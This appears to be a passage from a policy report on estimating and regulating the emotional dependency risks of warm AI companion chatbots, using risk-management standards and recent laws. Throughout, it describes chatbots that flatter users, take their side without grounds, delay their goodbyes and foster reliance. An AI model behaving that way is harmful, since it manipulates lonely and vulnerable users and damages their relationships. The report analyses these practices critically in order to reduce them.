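In the trial, one more person showed the dependency profile for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Among 80,000 people, that gives 80,000 / 23, or about 3,500 extra cases. For warm, emotional conversations compared with cold, political ones, there was one extra case for every 11 people, which gives 80,000 / 11, or about 7,300.

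The lower figure suits this company better because the company is deciding how warm to make the assistant, and its 80,000 users will presumably bring their troubles to the assistant either way. The higher figure compares two products that differ in both manner and purpose.

Both figures may still be too high, because the trial compared versions that were far apart in warmth. The typical assistant released in 2025 was already slightly on the warm side, and an update might shift it by only a fraction of that distance. The number of extra cases shrinks in proportion to the effect:

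| Assumption | One extra case per | Extra people with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Warm instead of cold | 23 | about 3,500 |
| A quarter of that effect | 92 | about 870 |
| Warm and emotional instead of cold and political | 11 | about 7,300 |
| A quarter of that effect | 44 | about 1,800 |

The trial's statistical uncertainty widens the range further. The results are compatible with anything from zero to about 7,300 extra cases for warmth alone, and with roughly 2,000 to 13,000 for the combined exposure.

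The estimate also assumes that weekly users respond like participants who talked to the chatbot every weekday. Only 4% of British adults used AI in this way daily, and counting just those people would halve every figure in the table. But the survey's percentages include adults who never use AI, so the share among a chatbot's own users is probably higher. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so none of these figures measures the effect of having an assistant compared with having none.

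The figures also don't count people with a disorder, because the profile records only whether two trends went up or down. About 21% of people with a cold version also showed the profile. That would be 16,800 of the 80,000, and it is implausible that so many people are becoming addicted to a cold, formal program.

A calculation that van Vroonhoven describes helps to separate the profile from real harm. It splits the probability of harm (P) into the probability that a hazardous situation arises (P1) and the probability that it then leads to harm (P2):

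P = P1 × P2

Here P1 is the extra chance of showing the profile, 1 in 23. P2 is the chance that someone with the profile goes on to lose sleep, neglect friends or suffer some other real harm because of it. If P2 were 5%, the warmer version would harm about 175 of the 80,000 users, and if it were 1%, about 35. No study has measured P2, so the company should record 3,500 as an estimate of people with a possible warning sign and state that the number harmed is unknown.

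### What people gain, and what they would do instead

The analysis should describe benefits as carefully as harms, and separate what researchers have shown from what the company hopes. There is good evidence that users feel brief relief after a conversation, but the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues detected no lasting gain in health from warmth. Making the assistant warmer therefore seems to benefit users mostly by giving them pleasure, which the analysis should still count.

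The value of a benefit depends on what the user would do without the chatbot. Ruth could ring her sister. Someone who can't afford therapy or is on a long waiting list may have no such choice, and even a mediocre chatbot could be an improvement. Others would switch to another chatbot, perhaps one with weaker safeguards. A company can't assume that all its users have the same alternative, so it should ask them what they would do instead and estimate benefits and harms for each group.

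The analysis should also compare the chatbot with a realistic alternative version of the same product. An assistant that remembers Ruth's quarrel and asks whether she has spoken to her partner might comfort her as much as one that tells her she was right. If so, the comfort doesn't justify the flattery, because she could get it without being flattered.

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't specify the acceptable level. Senior managers set the policy for choosing the criteria, which go into the risk management plan before anyone evaluates the risks. The criteria need to come first because a team that has spent a year on a warmer assistant will find it easy to call almost any result acceptable.

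Many manufacturers use a risk chart. Van Vroonhoven's example has five levels of probability, from improbable to frequent, and four levels of severity, from minor to fatal. Each combination counts as negligible, worth trying to reduce, or unacceptable. The chart helps sort risks, but van Vroonhoven stresses that it can't serve as the criteria by itself. Mild reliance in thousands of users and a single death might both fall in the middle of the chart, though they call for very different responses.

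Specific limits are more useful, provided the company can measure them. Suppose the company decides to drop the warmer version if it adds one overreliant user per 1,000 after a year. If 2% of users are already overreliant, a trial would need about 315,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise to 2.1%. Even if the company enrolled all 80,000 of its weekly emotional users, it could reliably detect only an increase of about three per 1,000. It would appear to have met any stricter limit, even if the warmer version had exceeded it. The company should either choose a limit it can test or add a more sensitive early sign, such as failed attempts to cut down.

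Some criteria don't need a trial. The company could rule out replies that encourage suicide or discourage a user from leaving, even if the version that produces them benefits users on average.

### Controls and the risk that remains

ISO 14971 sets an order of preference for reducing a risk that is too high. The best option is to remove the hazard from the design. If that isn't possible, the manufacturer adds protection, such as a guard or an alarm. Warnings and instructions come last, because they depend on what the user does.

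For the company's assistant, the order might work like this:

1. Change the design. Stop rewarding replies that take the user's side without good grounds, and remove any that try to delay a goodbye.
2. Add protection. Detect signs of a crisis or growing overreliance and steer the person towards human help.
3. Inform the user. Explain that the assistant has no feelings, and that long use may affect habits.

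The notice at the bottom of this list is unlikely to help Ruth much, because she already knows that she is talking to a machine, though it costs little and leaves the product unchanged. Laffer likewise says that a label is often not enough and that designers should build in limits on overuse. A company should separately test how well its own measures work.

Controls can create risks, and the standard requires manufacturers to check for these new risks. For example, a reminder to take a break, or a much colder manner, might feel like rejection to someone in distress.

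After adding controls, the company estimates the remaining risks again. It should then assess them together, because several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. This is especially likely with a chatbot, because the harms may fall on the same users. Suppose 1% of a million users become overreliant and 1% lose touch with friends. If the two harms were unrelated, only about 100 people would suffer both, but if they always affected the same people, 10,000 would. AIBM's brief suggests that risk is concentrated in heavy users, many of them vulnerable and isolated, so the true number could be much closer to 10,000. Those people would also suffer most if the chatbot disappeared.

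If the remaining risk is still too high and further controls are impractical, the manufacturer can weigh it against the benefits. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, the manufacturer has to modify the product, restrict its intended use (for example, by excluding vulnerable groups) or abandon it under ISO 14971. If the manufacturer goes ahead, it must tell users about any significant risks that remain.

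### Monitoring and withdrawal

A medical device manufacturer that follows ISO 14971 keeps collecting information after release, including information about similar products, without waiting for complaints. This is essential for detecting slow emotional change, which users may not report. A user is unlikely to complain, for example, that her chatbot is so understanding that she hardly calls her sister. As well as its logs, the company needs repeated surveys and a comparison group.

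Before release, the company should also decide what would make it withdraw the warmer version, and how, since a firm in a hurry or short of money may not manage to plan this later. If the new version handles suicidal users worse than the old one, the company should restore the old one immediately. If overreliance slowly passes the agreed limit, an abrupt change could hurt the users who rely on the chatbot most. The company could first stop offering the warmer version to new users, then give existing users notice, a way to export their conversations and help with the change.

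### What the AI standards add

ISO 14971 provides the procedure but does not address chatbots. The IEEE standards supply much of the missing content. IEEE (2024) covers the development, deployment and decommissioning of systems that emulate empathy. Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021) reports that, during drafting, the working group planned to combine requirements with tools that developers could use to assess their own products. Ben Bland, who chaired the group, argued in IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?* that makers must explain to anyone affected how a system selects emotional data, builds a picture of someone's feelings and acts on it. For the company's assistant, that would include explaining what it stores about Ruth's quarrels and how this changes its replies.

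The newer standard, IEEE 7014.1-2026, deals specifically with AI companions and assistants. The Emotional AI Lab lists its subjects, which include deception, manipulation, emotional dependency, sycophancy, crises and the imitation of dead people. Its 29 recommendations run from a product's first concept to its closure. According to McStay, designers should:

- explain to new users that the system can respond to feelings without having any, and repeat this during long sessions
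- mark replies that simulate support
- look for early signs of dependency
- steer distressed users towards human help.

The standard also recommends considering how well users of different ages understand the technology, and excluding sexual or violent content where appropriate. A company could use the standard as a checklist to check for hazards it has missed. The standard advises looking for signs of dependency, but the company would need the rest of the risk analysis to estimate how many users will become dependent and to decide how many would be too many.

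ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how AI systems affect individuals, groups and society, through foreseeable as well as intended applications (ISO, 2025). Such an assessment should include Ruth's partner and sister as well as Ruth. It should also include the possibility that people in general become less willing to listen to one another, which an analysis of individual users would miss. The guidance also covers when to carry out an assessment, how to document it and how to fit it into a company's other risk management (IEC, 2025).

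The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary and more concerned with how a company organises the work. It has four functions. "Govern" assigns responsibility, for example by naming the person who can stop the release. "Map" establishes how and where people will use the system. "Measure" assesses and tracks the risks, and "manage" decides which to act on and how. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists emotional entanglement among the risks to consider. Like ISO 14971, the framework leaves the acceptable level of risk to the organisation. It also warns that failing to measure a risk doesn't show that it is high or low.

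### Where methods made for accidents fit badly

Van Vroonhoven traces the growth of structured risk analysis to aviation, space flight and nuclear power after the Second World War. A typical accident in those industries begins with a fault or mistake and ends in visible damage. A user's emotional habits may change without any fault or mistake, and at no identifiable moment. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider products that are working normally, but the usual tools still need adapting in several ways.

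Engineers often express probability per use, which works for a mishandled crisis. If each of 300 conversations with someone at risk carried an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a dangerous reply, the chance of at least one would be 26% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). A per-use probability doesn't work for Ruth's calls to her sister, because her 25th conversation with the chatbot matters mainly because of the 24 before it. For gradual harm, a company should estimate the share of people affected after six months or a year.

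Multiplying P1 by P2 also treats exposure as fixed, but using a chatbot can lead someone to use it more. If the comfort Ruth gets leads her to use it 5% more each month, her use will be about 80% higher after a year. An analysis based on her first month would underestimate the risk, so the company has to update its figures as use changes.

ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A friendship that lapses without making anyone ill may not count. The company should add categories for loss of relationships, independence and the ability to cope, and describe mild and severe cases of each. Otherwise the analysis could omit the changes that matter most to users' lives.

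The hardest problem is that warmth can be both the hazard and the reason people use the product. Removing all warmth from an assistant, unlike rounding off a sharp edge on a device, would remove some of its value. The company therefore has to look for a level of warmth that does more good than harm, and that level may differ between users.

### Objections to the whole exercise

Critics may say that an analysis like this makes guesses look like measurements. The worked estimate runs from zero to 13,000 people, depending on the assumptions, and the number who would come to real harm is unknown. ISO (2020), the guidance to ISO 14971, includes a section on risks whose probability nobody can estimate. In such cases, a company can judge a risk by its severity and how easily it could be reduced.

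A company can still make some decisions when the estimated range is wide. Replies that discourage people from leaving are easy to remove and offer users little, so the company should remove them whether they would affect 100 people or 10,000. Whether to make the assistant warmer is harder to decide. If the company would go ahead at 870 extra cases but not at 7,300, it needs a trial. Reporting 3,478 cases without the assumptions behind that figure makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

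A small average change can also hide severe harm to a few users. An average decline of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that six people in 100 got worse by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed. The company should therefore report the average, the share of people who cross a serious threshold, and separate results for the vulnerable groups it named at the start. It shouldn't let mild relief for many users cancel out a preventable death. But Van Vroonhoven also points out that analysts who consider only the worst outcome can overlook milder harms that are common enough to matter more.

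A company can let adults who accept the risk choose a friendlier tone and still restrict practices that they or others haven't agreed to. Ruth may know that she rings her sister less and prefer things that way, and it would be presumptuous for a company to overrule her. But her partner hasn't agreed to be harmed by one-sided advice, and Ruth hasn't chosen to have the chatbot delay her when she tries to leave.

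Months of use may have shaped what Ruth wants, as Kirk and Gabriel warn. But that argument could justify overriding almost any preference, so a company should rely on it only with evidence that users regret their habits. Laffer accepts that AI partners can help elderly and isolated people but says they must not completely replace human relationships. That is a reasonable aim for Ruth, but if a company enforced it by limiting the chatbot, someone housebound with no family would lose company and get none in its place.

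Finally, ISO 14971 leaves the manufacturer to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a company that earns more when users keep using its chatbot has an interest in setting a high limit. AAMI acknowledges that stakeholders value risks and benefits differently, and that people judge a risk partly by whether it seems involuntary or falls on a vulnerable group.

According to Technology and Society, the group that drafted the first IEEE standard generally agreed that it shouldn't prescribe one correct set of ethics, but worried that vague guidance would have little force or serve as "ethical whitewashing". McStay now argues that a standard has little effect until regulators build it into their codes or purchasing rules.

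Until they do, the company could publish its limits before the trial and give an independent panel access to the full analysis. The panel should include current and former users, partners or parents of users, and clinicians, and have the power to delay a release. Its members might never agree on how much comfort would justify one more case of overreliance. But the company would have to state its own answer, and people with nothing to gain from the product could challenge it.

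## Which safeguards work, and which does the law require?

Standards such as IEEE's are voluntary, but since late 2025 several governments have made some safeguards compulsory. Many of the new laws were passed in response to teenagers' deaths, so they focus on children and suicide. The evidence behind the laws is mostly indirect, because the main trials of loneliness and attachment compared kinds of chatbot or amounts of use rather than testing safeguards.

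### The main laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and covers users of all ages. California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT has many other uses, so it probably counts as a companion chatbot.

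A stricter Californian law, SB 1119, protects under-18s and is named after Adam Raine. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, with support from OpenAI, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to the statute in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). It also deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, without setting a later date for that change. Californian laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so the old duties seem to lapse six months before most of the new ones start.

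New York's second law bans 12 types of chatbot feature for minors from 1 January 2027, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Oregon and Washington have laws on companion chatbots that start the same day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover public services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to the translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). It is unclear how they apply to a general-purpose assistant that people also confide in.

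Two articles of the European Union's AI Act are relevant to companion chatbots, although the Act has no section on them. Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation. The company does not have to have intended the effect, and the Act's preamble includes harms that build up over time. Article 50 requires providers to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

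| Law | In force | Who is covered | Duty to assess or report emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Manipulation ban from 2 February 2025; disclosure duty from 2 August 2026 | People in the EU | No specific duty |
| New York companion law | 5 November 2025 | All users of AI companions | None |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | All users of companion chatbots, with extra duties to known minors | None, but yearly reports on crisis referrals from 1 July 2027 |
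| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Users in China of services offering continuing emotional interaction | Must respond to signs of dependence; must file safety assessments |
| New York's law on unsafe features | 1 January 2027 | Under-18s | Works through bans on features |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Under-18s | Must assess the risk of severe emotional harm before release |

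### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

A reminder that a chatbot is not human can correct a false belief or interrupt someone absorbed in a conversation. New York requires one at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and at least every three hours after that, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). SB 243 requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. For known minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours that includes a message to take a break. Washington will require hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

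Few users would see a reminder that appears every three hours. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, no participant averaged even half an hour a day. The reminder would mostly reach very heavy users, such as the woman who spent 15 hours a day with her ChatGPT companion, and many of them already know they are talking to software.

In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could harm some of these users (summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). People who knowingly seek out a chatbot learn nothing from being told what it is. For someone isolated, hearing that their one source of support isn't human "may backfire by making them feel even more alone", Laestadius said in a statement quoted by The Independent. A reminder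 might also encourage people to reveal more, since a machine won't judge them, although what they say lacks the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer (WUWM, 2026).

There is good evidence that people can get relief from a chatbot they know is a machine. The claim that reminding them it is a machine increases loneliness is a reasonable conjecture. In experiments on single replies, an AI label made people feel less heard, but those people had no bond with the writer. A reminder could also reduce comfort in the short term and prevent a harmful attachment later. According to MSUToday (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't reject reminders altogether, and they call for research on how reminders affect dependence and how best to word them.

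Researchers could randomly assign isolated users to see no reminder, a plain statement that the chatbot is AI, or that statement plus a question about who they might call. They would need to measure loneliness the same evening and contact with people some months later, because a reminder could improve one and worsen the other.

### Breaks and time limits

A time limit should leave more of the day for sleep and other people. The closest evidence comes from a study by Zhao and colleagues, whose participants became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks. But they were paid to stop, and most had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the study is weak evidence of how a time-limit pop-up would affect a devoted user of a companion app.

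Research on other technology suggests that the design of a limit affects how well it works. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let some smartphone users set their own daily limits on social media and similar apps, which cut their use of those apps by about 16%. Compulsory limits may be easier to evade. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed about seven billion hours of video-game play in China around the time the government restricted minors' gaming in 2019. They found no evidence that heavy play became less common, although their data did not separate minors from adults.

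SB 1119 will limit minors to one hour per session and two hours a day by default, and turn off push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings. The daily limit applies to all chatbots run by one company, so a teenager who reaches it can move to a competitor. The provision on time limits makes no exception for a child in distress. If a 15-year-old starts to describe suicidal thoughts in the 59th minute, the company will need to make sure the limit doesn't cut off the crisis support the same law requires.

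China requires reminders after two hours of continuous use, but accounts differ on which users must get them. Latham & Watkins describe them as required for users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction, whereas CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction* presents them as required for all users.

A chatbot can also let people leave when they want to. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues provide direct evidence for this safeguard. People left much sooner after a neutral farewell than after a hint of something more to come. Users lose little when such hints are removed. China requires services to stop promptly when a user asks to exit, and SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot discouraging a child from taking breaks. SB 243 and New York's companion law contain no similar rule for adults.

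### Encouraging contact with people

After Ruth's third quarrel in a month, the chatbot might ask whether she has told her sister. If Ruth then rings her sister, she keeps up the habit of confiding in her. Li and colleagues' trial with new students gives some reason to expect a benefit, since texting a fellow student reduced loneliness and texting a chatbot did not. But the researchers arranged those conversations, so the trial doesn't show how many people would contact someone because a chatbot suggested it.

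Suggesting that users ring someone for support could hurt those who have nobody to ring, and could send others back to an abusive partner. If the suggestion appeared after every message, users would soon ignore it. A chatbot would do better to ask who has helped before, and to suggest a support group or helpline if nobody has. To test this, a company could randomise the prompts and ask users a week later whom they had spoken to. Clicks on the prompt would be a secondary measure.

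The laws mostly forbid chatbots from drawing users away from other people. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from discouraging a child from raising health or safety concerns with a suitable adult or professional. China bans services designed to replace real social interaction and requires providers to encourage users in extreme distress to seek help. Neither SB 1119 nor China's rules require a chatbot to mention Ruth's sister after an ordinary quarrel.

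### Less relationship-seeking personas

A company can make its chatbot less intimate by stopping it from claiming to have feelings, inventing memories or telling users it missed them. This safeguard has the most direct experimental support. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for about every 23 people who used a cold version instead of a warm one, one fewer showed signs of dependency, though the true effect could be close to zero.

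Making a chatbot less warm has drawbacks. De Freitas and colleagues found that a caring chatbot relieved loneliness much more than a formal assistant did. In the Kirk trial, attachment peaked at the second-warmest version, so a company that made an extremely warm chatbot slightly less warm might increase users' attachment to it.

Targeting flattery may be a better safeguard. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a quarrel than critical replies did, whereas a warm tone made no detectable difference. A chatbot could therefore stay friendly to Ruth and still ask how her partner saw the evening.

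The law now sets detailed rules for chatbots that interact with minors. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions or a special understanding of the child, flattering the child disproportionately, or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. The wording leaves room for a chatbot to comfort a child without encouraging reliance. New York's new law also covers emotional dependency, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Fox Rothschild explains that the features it bans include flattery, emotional appeals and suggestions of a relationship with the user. Oregon requires companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors. Washington restricts asking minors for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going,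 according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that New York's wording leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company might stop its chatbot from saying "that sounds hard" as well as "I love you", even though "that sounds hard" may be all a worried teenager needs to hear.

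Adults have less protection. China bans chatbots from excessively catering to users of any age, inducing dependence and damaging their real relationships. In the EU, a companion chatbot that manipulated a lonely adult into staying might break Article 5 of the AI Act, but a regulator would have to show both a distorted decision and significant harm. Article 5 would be hard to apply to ordinary warmth that gradually changes whom someone confides in.

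### Limits on memory

Kirk and colleagues directly tested the effect of a chatbot's memory and found that it had little effect on most outcomes over a month. Longer use might give a different result, since four weeks of summaries is a short history compared with years of confidences. Without memory, a chatbot can't build up that shared history with its user, which might make the relationship seem less personal.

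Forgetting can also be dangerous. If someone describes a suicide plan on Monday, the chatbot should still have that information on Tuesday. Memory could help Ruth too, because a chatbot with a record of the last six quarrels can point out that she has stopped mentioning her sister. A company might therefore limit what memory is used for, keeping safety information and discarding private jokes.

SB 1119 requires memory of past conversations to be off by default for minors, except for information needed for a child's safety. Users aged 16 or over may continue a stored conversation if the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. For this age group, the law also requires controls that stop memory from reinforcing or extending earlier talk on risky topics. Governor Kathy Hochul said New York's new law will stop chatbots from keeping sensitive information about minors' physical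 and mental health.

### Responding to signs of overreliance

A company could respond in steps as the signs become stronger. If Ruth writes that only the chatbot understands her, the chatbot might ask who else knows about the quarrels. If the pattern lasts for months, the app could show her how her use has changed and offer a limit she can set. If she is losing sleep and has tried to stop, it could direct her to a person trained to help.

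Starting gently makes sense partly because detectors make mistakes. If 500 of a million users are overreliant, a detector might flag 400 of them in one month, along with about 1,000 other people. If the company takes stronger steps only with people flagged in two separate months, and errors are independent from month to month, it will reach 320 overreliant users and about one other person. In practice, errors would repeat. For example, a novelist who writes love scenes with the chatbot might be flagged every month.

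Even a correct response could do harm. Users may learn which phrases trigger it and stop writing them, or move to an app that doesn't check. Someone who has just called the chatbot their only friend may feel rejected if it suggests talking to others. Developers use simulated conversations to test whether the chatbot's replies follow their policies, but those tests don't show whether real users become less reliant on it. To find out, a company could randomly assign flagged users to different responses and follow them for several months, excluding anyone in immediate danger.

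China's rules come closest to requiring this safeguard. Providers must identify users with signs of excessive dependence or addiction and show them a pop-up saying that the content is AI-generated. This is a version of the reminder that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think could hurt dependent users.

### Crisis referral

When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot should respond with care and make it easy to reach human help. Some experimental evidence suggests that the way a referral is made affects whether people follow it. In a 2019 trial on the peer-support app Koko, Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock compared a standard referral with one that also addressed people's reasons for not using crisis services. People who received the second were 23% more likely to report using those services. The trial relied on self-reports and did not show that the referral prevented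 suicides.

A badly designed referral may feel like a rejection. If the chatbot pastes in a phone number and refuses to continue, someone who finally spoke up could decide not to try again. Unnecessary referrals are less harmful, but people who get a helpline number whenever they mention sadness may start to ignore it.

Nearly all the companion laws require safeguards against suicide and self-harm. SB 243 bars a companion chatbot from operating without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content that includes referrals to crisis services. New York requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). Washington's protocols must also identify eating disorders.

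SB 1119 adds a duty when the threat to a child is credible and imminent. The company must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line such as 988, the American suicide helpline. Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents, but at this stage the statute lets them use the crisis line instead. They must not notify a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. If the company knows that the child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. Teenagers who know about these alerts may confide less, so researchers should measure how many young people seek help as well as how many alerts companies send.

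In China, providers must intervene when they detect a threat to life and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The rule also covers adults, and could save someone who is alone, but it means the company needs to know whom to call before an emergency.

### Age limits

An age limit is meant to keep children away from products whose risks they struggle to judge. It works only if companies can tell who is a child. Users can give a false birth date, and stricter checks require them to share sensitive information. A complete ban would also take away some help with homework or a safe place to ask an embarrassing question. Long-term evidence on teenagers who use companion apps is too limited to show whether a ban would do more good than harm.

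None of the main American laws bans minors from chatbots altogether. SB 1119 requires companies either to determine a user's age, starting with information from the phone's operating system or app store, or to give everyone the main protections for children. New York requires companies to offer a choice of age checks, including at least one that does not rely on government identification, and to delete the age data afterwards. China bans virtual partners and family members for all minors. For other human-like services, children under 14 need a guardian's consent, and minors must use a special mode with time limits and parental controls.

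New York's Business Council opposed that state's bill, arguing in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the bill's definitions would catch educational and general-purpose tools and effectively cut minors off from them. Newsom made a similar argument in 2025 when he vetoed an earlier Californian bill. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025), he wrote that the state could not prepare young people for AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether". SB 1119 is a compromise, since it restricts how chatbots behave with children but lets children use them.

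### Retiring old versions carefully

When a company retires a model that people are attached to, it can give notice, let users export their conversations, keep the old version available for a while and offer support. Do and colleagues found that some kinds of distress rose more when companies gave no practical help. Their comparison was not randomised, so companies that helped may have differed in other ways. A company planning an update could test the effect of longer notice by randomly giving some users two weeks and others two months, then measuring their distress and how they coped.

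A long farewell may prolong grief, and an exported chat history could help a user rebuild the companion on an app with weaker safeguards. Keeping an old model available indefinitely is not a solution if the model is unsafe.

China requires companies to give users advance notice before closing a service, or prompt notice if that is impossible, and to let them copy their chat history. The closure rule doesn't clearly cover an update that keeps the service running but changes the chatbot's personality, which is what upset Replika and GPT-4o users. Neither SB 243 nor SB 1119 requires companies to warn users before retiring a version. SB 1119 does require a new risk assessment before a substantial change, which a careful company could use to consider what children will lose.

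### Do companies have to look for slow harm?

SB 243 will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and to describe their protocols. The count is hard to interpret because a rise from 10,000 referrals to 20,000 might mean more suicidal users, more users overall or a better detector. The report also doesn't have to cover dependence.

SB 1119 goes further by requiring a risk assessment before each new or substantially modified chatbot is released. But the assessment must cover emotional harm only if it is "severe and reasonably foreseeable" for a reasonable child. This may leave out a teenager who gradually stops confiding in friends, or one who is harmed because they are unusually vulnerable. Independent audits of whether companies follow the law begin by 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, which could include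 many makers of specialist companion apps.

In China, companies must file a safety assessment before launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers hours of use, users' ages and how the company identifies people in extreme situations. That could reveal very heavy use, but Latham & Watkins mentions no duty to follow users' relationships over time. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Oregon will require annual filings, but its summary doesn't mention measuring dependence.

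Penalties affect how seriously companies take these duties. China's fines reach only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), though regulators can also order a service to stop. SB 1119 allows up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, so one affecting 10,000 children could bring a $50 million penalty. Families can also sue, but for emotional harm they must show serious emotional distress. Adults in California can sue under SB 243 if a violation injures them. New York leaves enforcement of its companion law to the attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

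### A proposal to regulate gradual change

Shi and colleagues argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that laws like SB 243 concentrate on the wrong products and the wrong timescale. People often start confiding in an assistant they opened for work, and the effect on their habits comes from many conversations. They propose that regulators:

- state clearly that the rules cover general-purpose assistants
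- make companies tell new users that emotional conversations may reduce their preference for human support
- require a notice when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support
- separate emotional conversations from measures of engagement, such as time spent and return visits
- require prompts to talk to other people, and cap memory between emotionally supportive conversations
- make major platforms publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes with loneliness or less human contact.

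The proposal fits the way Ruth's habit forms much better than a three-hourly reminder does, but it goes further than the evidence supports. The warning to new users would rest largely on one 28-day trial of stated preferences, in which people assigned non-personal topics hardly changed. The audits would look for correlations, which may arise simply because lonely people use chatbots more. Regulators would learn more if companies had to randomise major changes in warmth or memory and report the effects.

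Privacy is a serious difficulty, because software must examine every conversation to notice that a request for help with an email has become a confession. Its flags would often be wrong. Shi and colleagues put emotional support at about 3% of conversations. If a detector found 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, then out of 1,000 conversations it would flag 27 correctly and about 49 by mistake. To track whether someone is withdrawing from people, the company must also keep a record of intimate matters over months, which is hard to reconcile with the proposed cap on memory. A company could store only a few counts on the user's device and let the user decide whether to share them with researchers, but auditors would then see data only from people who agreed.

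Large companies can afford audits and long studies more easily than small ones. Governments pay too. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) forecast major annual costs from an earlier version of the bill, which would have required the attorney general to publish a yearly report on companies' audits. Exempting small firms saves them money but leaves their users unprotected. Regulators could instead base requirements on the number of heavy users, or let small companies share the cost of one study.

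Another objection is that adults should be free to choose their own confidants. Notices and limits that users set for themselves preserve that freedom, but a compulsory cap on memory would restrict it. The cap would affect a housebound widower who values being remembered as well as someone who wants to cut down. For adults, a law could require companies to offer these controls and make them easy to find, and reserve compulsory limits for practices that few people would choose, such as a chatbot that argues when they say goodbye.
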